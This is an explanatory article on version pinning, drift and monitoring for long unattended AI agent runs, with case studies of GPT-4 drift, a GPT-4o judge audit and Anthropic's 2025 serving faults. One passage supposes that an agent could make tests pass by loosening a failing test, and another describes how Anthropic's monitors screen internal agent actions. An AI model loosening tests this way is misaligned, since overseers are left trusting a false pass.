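# Pinning a trusted model version and monitoring long unattended agent runs

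## What a pin holds fixed, and why long runs go unwatched

Version pinning means fixing the exact version of a software component so that it changes only when its user decides. Programmers have long pinned the libraries their programs depend on, because an automatic library update can break a program even when its own code hasn't changed. Teams that build on large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now pin the model too. Pinning matters most for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a task with tools, such as by opening files, running commands or querying databases. Some agents work for hours or days, and nobody reads most of what they do, so if the model changes for the worse, it may be a long time before anyone notices.

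### One night's work

Suppose a company wants to move its billing software, about 600 files, from an old database library to a new one. An engineer writes instructions, starts an agent at ten in the evening and goes home. The model receives the current state of the task (which files remain, what the last test printed) and responds with a request to use a tool, for example to open a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step, such as editing the file, running the tests or looking at the failures. This cycle is called the agent loop. By eight in the morning, the loop has run 2,000 times, about once every 18 seconds.

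The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the task), provides the tools, trims the conversation when it grows too long for the model, sets permissions and retries failed calls. The overnight job is an unattended run because no person reads the steps as they happen.

### The layers under a model name

At least seven layers determine how the agent behaves that night.

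| Layer | In the migration | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, learned in training, that turn input into output | The provider |
| Serving software | The provider's routers, safety classifiers and text-sampling code | The provider |
| Request settings | The effort setting, which governs how much the model reasons before it answers; the limit on output length | The team, or whoever sets the defaults |
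| Harness | Trimming of the conversation, permissions, retry rules | The team or the harness's maker |
| Prompt | The system prompt and the engineer's instructions | The team or the harness's maker |
| Tools | The file editor, the search command, the test runner | The team or each tool's maker |
| Outside environment | The code repository, the package registry, the test database | Anyone with access |

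Strictly, the prompt and the tools belong to the harness. They have rows of their own because different people change them on different days.

A model identifier is the name that a program sends with each request to select a model, and it covers only the first row. *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, says that the weights behind an identifier stay constant for the identifier's lifetime. It says that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the code that picks each next piece of text from the probabilities that the model computes) can change, which occasionally makes a minor difference to behaviour. The guide also says that Anthropic does not update the "weights or configuration" of an existing identifier. The two statements conflict unless "configuration" is read narrowly.

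Anthropic says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a developer notices odd behaviour on a previously stable identifier. This assumes that the other five layers haven't changed, but often they have. A harness may update itself overnight, and a request that leaves out the effort setting uses whatever default applies that day. The package registry may offer a newer version of the database library at midnight than it did at ten, so that the agent migrates to a different target from the one the engineer tested. A team can rule these causes out only if it kept a run record, which lists every version and setting the run used.

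Some of the lower layers are easier to pin than the model. A team can copy its prompt into version control, freeze the tools in a container image and list exact library versions in a lock file. It can't pin the provider's serving software, so it can only watch for the effects of changes there.

### Snapshots, aliases and known-good versions

A snapshot is a model version with its own fixed identifier, which the provider promises not to reassign to another version. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version. For Anthropic's earlier models, the difference was visible in the name. `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, which includes a date, is a snapshot, and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest snapshot of that minor version. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic said it typically moved aliases to a new snapshot within a week of release, and recommended using specific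 versions in production. An overnight job that called the alias could therefore use one model on Monday and another on Thursday, even if its configuration files hadn't changed.

Starting with the 4.6 generation of Claude models, an identifier without a date can be a pinned snapshot. Anthropic states that `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, although it looks like the older aliases, and calls the contrary belief a common misconception. A team that learned the earlier rule would wrongly conclude that it had no pin. It is more dangerous to see that the dateless 4.6 name is safe and assume the same of the dateless 4.5 name, which is an alias.

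Customers can use Claude models through Anthropic or through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. In 2025 Anthropic told developers that models with the same snapshot date are identical on all platforms and do not change. Given the later note on serving infrastructure, this is best read as a statement about the model itself. A team that moves a pinned model from one cloud to another keeps the same weights but may get different software around them.

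A team therefore wants to keep more than a model snapshot. A known-good version is a complete configuration that has passed the team's own tests and worked in real runs. It includes the model identifier and all the layers the team controls. If an upgrade goes badly and an engineer restores the old model but keeps the new prompt, she has created a third configuration that nobody has tested.

A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. For example, a team adopts a new snapshot, and the agent stops running the full test suite before it marks a file as done. Drift is a change in behaviour over time with no deliberate change by the user. Users of GPT-4 found that behaviour can drift while the model name stays the same. Drift can also cause a regression.

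Neither word fits ordinary variation between runs. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs of the same system. Even a perfect pin on every layer would fix only the range of likely behaviour, not the individual answer, so a single good or bad night is weak evidence about whether the system has drifted. Badagi and colleagues also warn that a system that passes its tests today may fail tomorrow because the provider quietly updated the model. That warning applies fully to an alias. With a snapshot of the kind Anthropic describes, a quiet update can change the serving software but not the weights, so the risk is smaller, though nobody outside the provider can say in advance how small.

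### Which steps carry the load

Holding a known-good version has a price. The team forgoes newer and perhaps better models, and it has to test again whenever it does move. That price is worth paying for some steps of a run and hardly for others, so a team needs a way to tell them apart. A load-bearing step is one whose error would be costly and would probably pass unnoticed into later work. As a rough measure:

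load = (cost of an error) × (chance that no later check catches it)

Three steps from the migration, with invented figures, show how the load varies. First, the agent writes a function that rounds amounts of money as they pass into the new database. If it rounds wrongly, the company sends out false invoices, which take 200 hours of staff time to correct. The old tests don't cover fractions of a cent, so the chance of missing the error is perhaps 60%, and the load, which is the product of the two, is 120 hours. Later the agent edits a file and may leave out a bracket. Broken code in the live billing system would also take up 200 hours, but the compiler fails to catch a missing bracket perhaps once in 10,000 times, so the load is about a minute. The agent may also write a misleading comment, which has a 90% chance of surviving and would confuse somebody for an hour, so its load is 54 minutes.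 The rounding function is the load-bearing step, so the company might reasonably keep the tested model for code that handles money and try a new one on the comments.

The measure deliberately leaves out how likely the error is, because changing the model changes that likelihood, and nobody knows the new value until the new version has done a good deal of work. Cost and detection depend mostly on the company's own software and can be roughly estimated beforehand.

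Both factors are easy to underrate. The damage from an error grows with the number of later steps that build on it, so a faulty rounding function written at step 40 and copied into 300 files does more damage than the same function written at step 1,990. Checks also miss more than their owners tend to think. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a retrospective analysis in which one check would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Those bugs had already got past whatever checks were in place, so catching a third is respectable, but the other two thirds would have got through again. A check is weaker still when the same agent writes both the code and its test, because one misunderstanding can shape both.

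### What length does to small errors

Let each step of a run go wrong with probability *p*, independently of every other step, and suppose that nothing ever repairs an error. A run of *n* steps contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the agent errs on one step in a thousand (*p* = 0.1%), a 20-step run fails about 2% of the time and a 2,000-step run about 86% of the time. For the longer run to fail only 2% of the time, the error rate per step would have to fall a hundredfold, to one in 100,000.

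Real agents differ from this model in two ways. First, they repair some of their errors. When the agent in the migration leaves out a bracket, the compiler reports an error, the report enters the loop as the next result, and the model fixes the line. If the agent fixes nine errors in ten this way, the rate of lasting errors falls to one in 10,000 steps and the 2,000-step run fails about 18% of the time. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* mentions error correction among the reasons many people expect the length of task that AI systems can complete to grow faster than a simple exponential trend. But the agent fixes only the errors that produce a report, and a wrong rounding rule produces none. The errors left in the morning are therefore disproportionately silent ones, which are also the most likely to score high on the load-bearing measure.

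Second, errors cluster. An agent that misreads the new library's date rules at step 300 will probably misread them in every file that contains a date, and a fault in the provider's serving software may spoil two hours of work without affecting the rest. The original rate of one error in a thousand steps gives an average of two errors per run. If those errors arrive in clumps of ten (an illustrative number, not a measured one), again only about 18% of runs fail, but each failed run contains eleven errors on average. The team sees several good nights in a row and then a very bad one, so the average of two errors per run does not describe what happens on either kind of night.

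Existing measurements agree with the direction of the simple formula. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found that Claude's success rate falls as the time a human would need for the task increases. But the length of task that models can complete has grown a lot. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites a result of "at least" 16 hours for the model Claude Mythos Preview from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Those hours are the time a skilled person would need, and METR's headline measure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The figure is therefore not evidence that an agent can run for 16 hours of clock time without a serious error.

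Run length matters for pinning as well as monitoring. Suppose a new version doubles the rate of lasting errors, from one in 10,000 steps to one in 5,000. In 20-step tests, the failure rate rises from 0.2% to 0.4%, a difference that a few hundred tests would probably not reveal. Over 2,000 steps, it rises from about 18% to about 33%. A team that tries the new version only on short tasks may not discover the regression until the overnight migration is running.

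### Why nobody reads it all

Someone could check the run by reading its trace, the ordered record of model calls, tool calls and results, but at 30 seconds a step, the migration's 2,000 steps would take 16 hours and 40 minutes to read, longer than the agent took to produce them. Asking a person to approve each action isn't much better. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* reports that when a task requires dozens of actions, users sometimes tune out the repeated requests for approval. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode that shows the whole plan for approval before work starts, which focuses the user's attention where their judgment matters most. But an engineer who approves a sound plan at ten in the evening still doesn't know whether the agent is following it at step 900.

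Larger operations have given up on having people read everything. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes figures on how the company oversees its own agents. About 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor screened every action before it ran and analysed more than a billion decisions that month. Reading a billion decisions in a month, at ten seconds each, would take some 17,000 full-time readers. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, a figure Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reported for Reuters. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further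 automated review. About 50 of those a week reached a person, according to Mint.

Those monitors look for threats and for worrying behaviour that builds up gradually across agents. They would presumably pass an agent that writes a rounding rule wrong by a fraction of a cent but otherwise behaves normally. Tests and reviewers still have to check whether the work is correct, and reviewers are short of time. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June 2026. The load has not eased since. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* cites the company's stock-market filing, which says that each engineer contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code a day from July to September as in 2024.

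Teams usually compromise by reading only the end result. Badagi and colleagues point out that an agent can reach a correct final answer by an incorrect path, which the answer alone will not reveal. In the migration, all tests might pass in the morning because the agent converted the code properly, or because at step 1,400 it loosened a test that kept failing. Only the trace would show which happened, and the team cannot count on the provider to have it. When Anthropic studied agent behaviour across its customers' traffic, it had to analyse actions in isolation and could not reconstruct how they fit into longer sequences. It could follow whole runs only in Claude Code, its own product. A company that builds its own harness therefore has to record the run itself.

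## A fixed model name with changing answers: GPT-4 and GPT-4o

By the summer of 2023, many users of OpenAI's GPT-4 were convinced that it had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested this by giving the same questions to two dated snapshots of GPT-4, from March and June 2023, that OpenAI offered to programmers. It also compared two snapshots of the older GPT-3.5 in the same way. The researchers left the system prompt at its default and kept randomness in the answers low, so most of any large difference had to come from the version.

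In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 whole numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Another test used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises with an automatic checker. The researchers sent each reply straight to the checker, which accepted 52% of GPT-4's answers in March and 10% in June.

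Both versions had dates, so a program pinned to the March snapshot would have kept its March behaviour as long as OpenAI offered that snapshot. The study is evidence of what can happen under an undated name such as "GPT-4". It includes no case of a pinned snapshot changing.

### Lost ability or changed habits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon objected in an essay, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They distinguished a model's capability, meaning what it can do, from its behaviour, meaning what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model acquires its capabilities during months of expensive pre-training, which its maker never repeats. The maker regularly fine-tunes the model, which is cheaper and shapes its behaviour. One would therefore expect behaviour to change between March and June while capability stayed roughly the same.

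The prime test supported them. Its first version contained only primes, so "yes" was always the right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "composite". The apparent collapse in skill on the original test was therefore a change in which answer the model guessed.

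Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own, and the fall from 84.0% to 51.1% comes from this revised test. The revision doesn't fully answer the objection, because their composites were easier to identify than Narayanan and Kapoor's. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. A model that recognised only these and called everything else prime would score 83.7%, almost exactly the March result. The match could be a coincidence, but Chen and colleagues report that the March version correctly identified composites divisible by 2 or 5, and they print one of its replies, which includes the false statement that 4,323 is not divisible by 3. The 84% is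 therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could ever test whether a number was prime.

The model's behavior had still changed. The prompt asked it to think step by step. The March version did, in replies averaging 638 characters, while the June version mostly skipped the steps and gave an answer of about four characters. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this difference. The instruction to reason raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made almost no difference in June.

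The coding result was mostly due to punctuation. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version wrapped its programs in the triple quotation marks that make code display neatly in a chat window, and the checker rejected them as invalid. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% of the problems and the March version 52%. The June version was therefore better at programming, though worse at following the format. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

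### Why the distinction doesn't save a pipeline

If a harness ran the model's reply as code without cleaning it, its success rate on those 50 problems would have fallen from 52% to 10% with the move from the March version to the June version. With a few extra lines to strip the quotation marks, the rate would have risen from 52% to 70%. A team using the first harness and a team using the second would have had good reason to reach opposite conclusions about the same upgrade.

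Formatting can also change in the user's favour. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 in a question-answering agent built with LangChain, a software framework, that requires each reply in a set format. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one example, the March version found the right answer, but the agent returned an error because the reply was in the wrong format.

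Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that code may break if the model underneath it changes its behaviour, and that a frustrated user gets little comfort from hearing that the capability still exists. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) likewise doubted that GPT-4 had declined, and thought people were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off, but he asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed in undocumented ways every few months.

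In the overnight migration of the billing software, stray quotation marks would do less harm than a model that stopped reasoning before it answered. The compiler would reject the first file that contained the quotation marks, and the engineer might lose a night's work. Without the reasoning, the model's replies would still have the right form, but their content would be worse. In the prime test, the easiest warning sign to check was the length of the reply, which fell by more than 99%. A pass rate can be much less sensitive. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some old errors and made new ones, and these changes mostly cancelled out in the average.

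### The GPT-4o judge that went to zero

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, claims that `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, a dated snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o, changed while its name stayed the same. The snapshot was being used to judge another model's answers.

The model being judged, DeepSeek-chat, could begin each task with any of 11 short instructions, such as "solve step by step" or "derive from first principles", which Liu calls strategies. Each strategy's weight set the chance that the program would pick it. In every round, DeepSeek-chat answered once with the picked strategy and once with a fixed baseline strategy, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. If the picked strategy won, its weight rose by 8%; otherwise it fell by 4%. The program then rescaled all the weights to sum to one. Over 30 rounds, the weights shifted towards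 the strategies whose answers GPT-4o tended to choose.

Liu trained one set of weights on text tasks and another on visual tasks (which, for this judge, were written descriptions and not images). A third set began with the text-trained weights and then went through the visual training. The coupling coefficient compares the third set with the second:

γ = ‖**w**(text, then visual) − **w**(visual only)‖ / ‖**w**(visual only)‖

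The double bars mean the ordinary length of a vector. If the earlier text training doesn't change the weights, γ is zero. With two strategies, if the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 after visual training alone but 0.2 and 0.8 after text and then visual training, γ is about 1.03. The coefficient measures how far the judge's preferences on one kind of task carry over to another, not how accurate the judge is.

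In May 2026, coupling from text to visual tasks averaged 1.176 over eight repetitions, with values from 0.74 to 1.74. In June, Liu repeated the experiment with the same protocol and model identifier, and all eight repetitions gave zero. Coupling from visual tasks to text also fell, from 1.089 to zero. Liu concludes that "the only plausible explanation is a silent model update".

The two sets of eight values do not overlap, so chance is easy to rule out. A variant of the experiment with equal steps up and down had also given zero in June, possibly because of the equal steps. Liu addressed this possibility by running both variants again on 27 June, five times each, and both showed strong coupling.

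This last experiment also undermines the main conclusion. It used the same snapshot name, and the original variant gave a coefficient of 1.254. If OpenAI had permanently changed the snapshot between May and June, the result on 27 June should have been zero. OpenAI might have made a change and reversed it within weeks, but it is at least as plausible that the results differed because the requests went through different services. The May and June batches went through api2d, a proxy that passes requests on to the model, and the rerun went through DMXAPI. Liu counts a run through DMXAPI as a completed replication on the official API in one passage, but writes in another that nobody attempted an official replication, so it is unclear whether any requests went directly to OpenAI.

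Routes of this kind have a poor record. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied third-party services that sell indirect access to well-known models without documenting where the requests go, which they call shadow APIs. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and examined three closely. Of 24 endpoints (addresses that each offer a named model), 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to selected prompts with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the three services. Zhang and colleagues mask the providers' names, so none of this shows that api2d substituted a model. They also stress that a failed fingerprint test is evidence of substitution but not proof.

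The zeros are suspicious. Under Liu's rule, every round changes a weight, whichever answer the judge prefers, and the strategies come up at random, so two separate training runs should almost never end on the same weights, even with a judge that has no preferences. Zero in every repetition looks more like an experiment in which no updates took place, perhaps because calls to the judge failed or the program couldn't read its replies. The weights would then have stayed at their starting values, and every difference would be zero.

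Liu had seen zeros like this before. In the same paper, Liu discards as a data artefact another GPT-4o measurement in which both the concentration of the weights and the accuracy were 0.0. In an earlier paper, *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (2026), Liu describes a series with a different judge that stopped after 7 of 30 runs because of unpaid API charges, and counts only the five runs with non-zero results as valid. The final weights from June could probably settle the matter, because if each of the 11 is one eleventh, the judge never changed them.

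The worker, DeepSeek-chat, could also have changed between the batches because its name didn't specify a version, although a new worker would hardly explain a row of exact zeros. The experiment shows that using a dated model name through an intermediary did not make the measurement repeatable. It does not establish that OpenAI altered the snapshot, and the claim of a silent update should carry little weight until someone reproduces the change through OpenAI's own API.

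### A judge needs its own pin

Whatever happened to GPT-4o in June, any team that uses one model to grade another can have the same trouble Liu had in tracing a change. Suppose a model grades every file that the migration agent converts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the nightly average falls from 0.82 to 0.74. The agent may have got worse, or the judge may have become stricter, and the team can't tell which from the average alone. If the team blames the agent, it may roll back a version that works well. A worse problem arises if the agent declines while the judge becomes more lenient, because the average can stay level and the team is unlikely to notice the decline.

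According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), an imperfect judge is good enough for a before-and-after comparison if its biases are the same both times, because they then cancel out. If a judge marks long functions down by 0.1, for example, this distorts the comparison only if the judge starts or stops doing so between the two measurements. The team should therefore pin the judge as carefully as the worker and list the judge's model identifier, scoring prompt and effort setting in the run record. The team should never upgrade the worker and the judge on the same night.

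A pin can't cover everything, so the judge also needs tests with known answers. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) builds these tests from anchors, a fixed set of items that people have already graded. The current judge regrades the anchors at regular intervals, and a program tracks the gap between its grades and the human ones. The agent never touches the anchors, so nothing it does can change the gap. In the migration, the anchors could be 40 old conversions that the company's engineers graded by hand. If the judge now marks those 0.08 lower as well, the judge has changed. If its grades on the anchors haven't changed, the team should look at the agent, or at whether that night's files were harder.

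Li runs two alarms, one for the worker's scores and one for the anchors. If both go off within a set number of items of each other, the program attributes the change to the judge, because a change in the judge makes the worker's scores unreliable. Li tested this by replacing one Gemini model with another partway through and by giving the judge a stricter scoring prompt. The program identified the change of model as judge drift in all 60 runs. With the stricter prompt and a window of 300 items, it was right in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second kind of task. Li made these changes on purpose, so the tests show that the method can recognise a change in a judge, but not how often providers make one. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, a more common practice, raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

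A window of 300 items is half of the 600 files in the migration, so the alarms could come too late for a single night's run. Having the judge grade all 40 anchors before the run and again after it is simpler. At the price Li paid per judgement, those 80 judgements would cost about 12 cents, though the actual cost would be higher because source files are longer than Li's test items. Only a change in the judge can change the anchors' grades, but the anchors don't cover every way the judge can change. If none of the 40 conversions involves rounding money, a judge that has stopped noticing bad rounding will pass this check.

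To guard against zeros like Liu's, the grading program should also count the calls it made to the judge and the replies it could read. A missing grade should stop the comparison, because if the program silently records it as zero or skips it, a failed connection can be mistaken for a real result.

### What the providers promise about names

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer fixed model names. In August 2026, OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.6 Sol*, for a model released that year, said that snapshots let a user fix a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". Anthropic's current guide, which is undated but lists Claude Opus 5 from July 2026, promises that "the underlying model remains constant for the lifetime of that ID". OpenAI's promise is broader because it covers behaviour, which is what users care about. But it is harder to enforce, because it doesn't specify which parts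 stay fixed or how much variation still counts as consistent. Anthropic's promise is narrower and more exact, covering the model but not the serving software.

| Name in the request | What it selects | Commitment or event |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-5.6-sol` | A snapshot | "performance and behavior remain consistent" (OpenAI, August 2026) |
| `gpt-5.6` | An alias for `gpt-5.6-sol` | OpenAI's page makes no promise that it will keep the same target |
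| `claude-sonnet-4-6` | A snapshot | "remains constant for the lifetime of that ID" (Anthropic, 2026) |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | An alias for the newest dated snapshot | Moves "typically within a week of the new release" (Anthropic, 2025) |
| `gemini-3-pro-preview` | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, since March 2026 | Google redirected the name |

In OpenAI's model names, the number stands for the generation, and the words Sol, Terra and Luna stand for tiers of capability, as Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol And New Model Family* explains. The newsletter article *Nothing Lasts Forever* warns that the model under a tier name can change without notice. The reseller APIYI says only that each tier can evolve on its own schedule, which could just mean that OpenAI will release a new Sol before a new Luna. OpenAI's own page contradicts the newsletter for the full name, because it lists `gpt-5.6-sol`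 as a snapshot, and the only one. The shorter `gpt-5.6` is an alias, so a team that wants to pin the model should use the full name. That name has no date, but as with Anthropic's newer names, this doesn't prove that the model behind it will change.

According to *AI Model Tracker*, a third-party log of changes, Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026 and redirected its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The name includes a version number, so an engineer could easily have assumed it was pinned. The tracker also lists a similar change at OpenAI, where requests for several old GPT-4 models, including the dated `gpt-4-0314`, would go to GPT-4.1 after 26 March. If that is right, even a dated name can return a different model once the original has been retired. An error would be safer for an unattended run because it would stop the work instead of continuing it with an untested model.

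A model that changes under a fixed name can cause worse problems than a broken parser. Kaplan cites an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name, which OpenAI can point to updated versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Silent Updates* (2026) raises a related problem for regulators and auditors, who may hold safety documents for one model while customers receive another.

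Users can check some of these promises themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of sending a model the single letter "x" and requesting one token (a word or piece of a word) along with the log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each of several possible tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly between requests even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over repeated requests. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. An hourly check at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 would cost 14 cents a year.

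Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these numbers. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the replies and costs a thirtieth as much as the alternatives.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and flagged over 30 likely changes. Most were at companies that host openly published models, such as Fireworks, where endpoints changed an average of about 2.2 times a year. The method detects any lasting shift in a model's output but cannot show whether the cause was new weights, an altered system prompt or different hardware.

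## Degraded Claude output in 2025 and 2026: six faults under unchanged model names

Anthropic has twice explained publicly why Claude's output had got worse. In September 2025 it described three faults in the software that runs Claude on its servers, and in April 2026 it described three changes to Claude Code. None of the six altered the model weights, so a team that had pinned a snapshot could still get worse work from the same model it had tested.

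### Wrong servers and stray characters

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's router began sending some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers being prepared for a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. Those requests got worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, misrouted many more requests. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but the rollout took until 16 September on its own platform and until 18 September on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models.

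About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one misrouted message, which is surprisingly few. If each request had carried an independent 0.8% risk of being misrouted, a user would have reached a 30% chance of at least one after about 45 requests. At the pace of the billing migration, an agent sends that many in a quarter of an hour, so nearly everyone would have had one after a month. The figure is lower partly because some users worked with other models. The routing was also "sticky". Once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too, so the misrouted requests were concentrated among fewer users.

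On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error. The error affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic withdrew the change.

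Errors like these are easy to spot. In the migration, the compiler would reject most of the broken lines and the agent would repair them, so by morning the main sign would be an unusual number of failed compilations. A check for characters outside the expected alphabet would catch others, and Anthropic has since added one to its deployment process. A misrouted request was harder to detect because its answer looked normal but was worse. Anthropic doesn't say how much worse, so nobody outside the company can work out how much damage the misrouting did.

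Customers learned the details late. Anthropic described the misrouting 35 days after it began, in a 9 September entry in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). In that entry, it named no fault in Opus 4.1 and promised only to keep watching reports about it. Eight days later, it confirmed that the corruption had affected Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August. A team that got strange results from an Opus 4.1 run on the night of 26 August and checked the log two weeks later would have found no explanation.

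### The same average, very different nights

Sticky routing matters more for a long run than for a single question. Take a run of 500 requests, a quarter of the billing migration, at the original misrouting rate of 0.8%. If the router made an independent mistake on each request, the chance that a run escaped entirely would be

0.992⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8%

About 98% of runs would then contain at least one misrouted request, with an average of four per run. With fully sticky routing, the first request would decide the server for the whole run, so the wrong server would answer all 500 requests in 0.8% of runs and none in the others. The average would still be four, because 0.8% of 500 is four.

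Anthropic's routing was in between, since follow-ups were likely, but not certain, to stay on the wrong server. The middle row of the table uses an illustrative 98% chance that the request after a misrouted one is also misrouted, which gives an average run of 50 misrouted requests.

| Routing | Runs touched | Misrouted requests in a touched run | Average over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 98% | About 4 | 4 |
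| Partly sticky | 8.5% | About 47 | 4 |
| Fully sticky | 0.8% | 500 | 4 |

An agent can often cope with four scattered bad answers, because the next step runs on a healthy server and may correct the mistake. Anthropic notes that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. When every answer comes from the wrong server, the same fault affects both the work and the agent's checks on it. Out of a thousand runs, independent misrouting would slightly degrade about 980, many with no lasting damage, while fully sticky misrouting would leave eight that the team might have to throw away.

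Those eight are hard to find by testing. Under fully sticky misrouting, a team that made ten test runs would have had a 92% chance of seeing only healthy ones. The fault was also hard for Anthropic to see in averages. Before 29 August, even if every misrouted answer had been useless, Sonnet 4's overall success rate would have fallen by less than 1% in relative terms.

A team might also run a canary task, a small task with a known answer, every hour during the night. But a canary normally runs as a separate conversation, so the router may send it to a healthy server while the migration is stuck on a faulty one. To find out whether a faulty server affected a particular run, the team needs evidence from that run's own trace.

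### How removing a workaround exposed a compiler fault

Anthropic also had a fault in its sampling code, which draws each token at random, favoring the more probable ones. To avoid nonsense, the code first discards improbable tokens, helped by top-k selection, which finds the *k* most probable tokens.

Suppose the migration agent is writing the function that rounds money and has just written `ROUND_HALF_`. The three most probable continuations are `EVEN` at 90%, `UP` at 7% and `DOWN` at 3% (the percentages are invented), and each completes the name of a real Python rounding rule. If *k* is 3 and the selection works, the agent writes `EVEN` nine times out of ten. If the selection drops the most probable token, only `UP` and `DOWN` remain, and their probabilities rise to 70% and 30%. The agent then always writes a rule that the model had given a probability of 7% or less. The program runs without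 an error, and because each token becomes part of the input for the next, the model continues from the wrong rule.

The fault's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token if the temperature, which controls randomness, was zero. At that setting, a model should always choose the most probable token. The token was dropped because the model computed its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into chip instructions, could convert some operations to 32 bits. Different parts of the program could then rank different tokens highest, and the most probable one could be lost. Anthropic added a workaround.

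In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch (it gives both the 25th and the 26th as the date). It then removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been masking a fault in top-k selection. To save time, the servers used an approximate version of top-k that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens, where they hardly matter. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

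A batch is a group of requests that a server processes together. Customers can't choose or see its size, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The fault also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so an engineer who used those tools to look for the fault could make it disappear.

Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the fault. It also rolled back the change on Sonnet 4, although it never reproduced the problem there.

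The repair could itself change the output. Anthropic switched to exact top-k selection and warned that this might slightly change which tokens were kept near the cut-off, and that in rare cases users might want to adjust their sampling settings. Within a few weeks, a customer who had pinned Haiku 3.5 could have received answers from at least three versions of the sampling code under the same model name.

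### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

The complaints of spring 2026 had different causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to changes in the software around the model.

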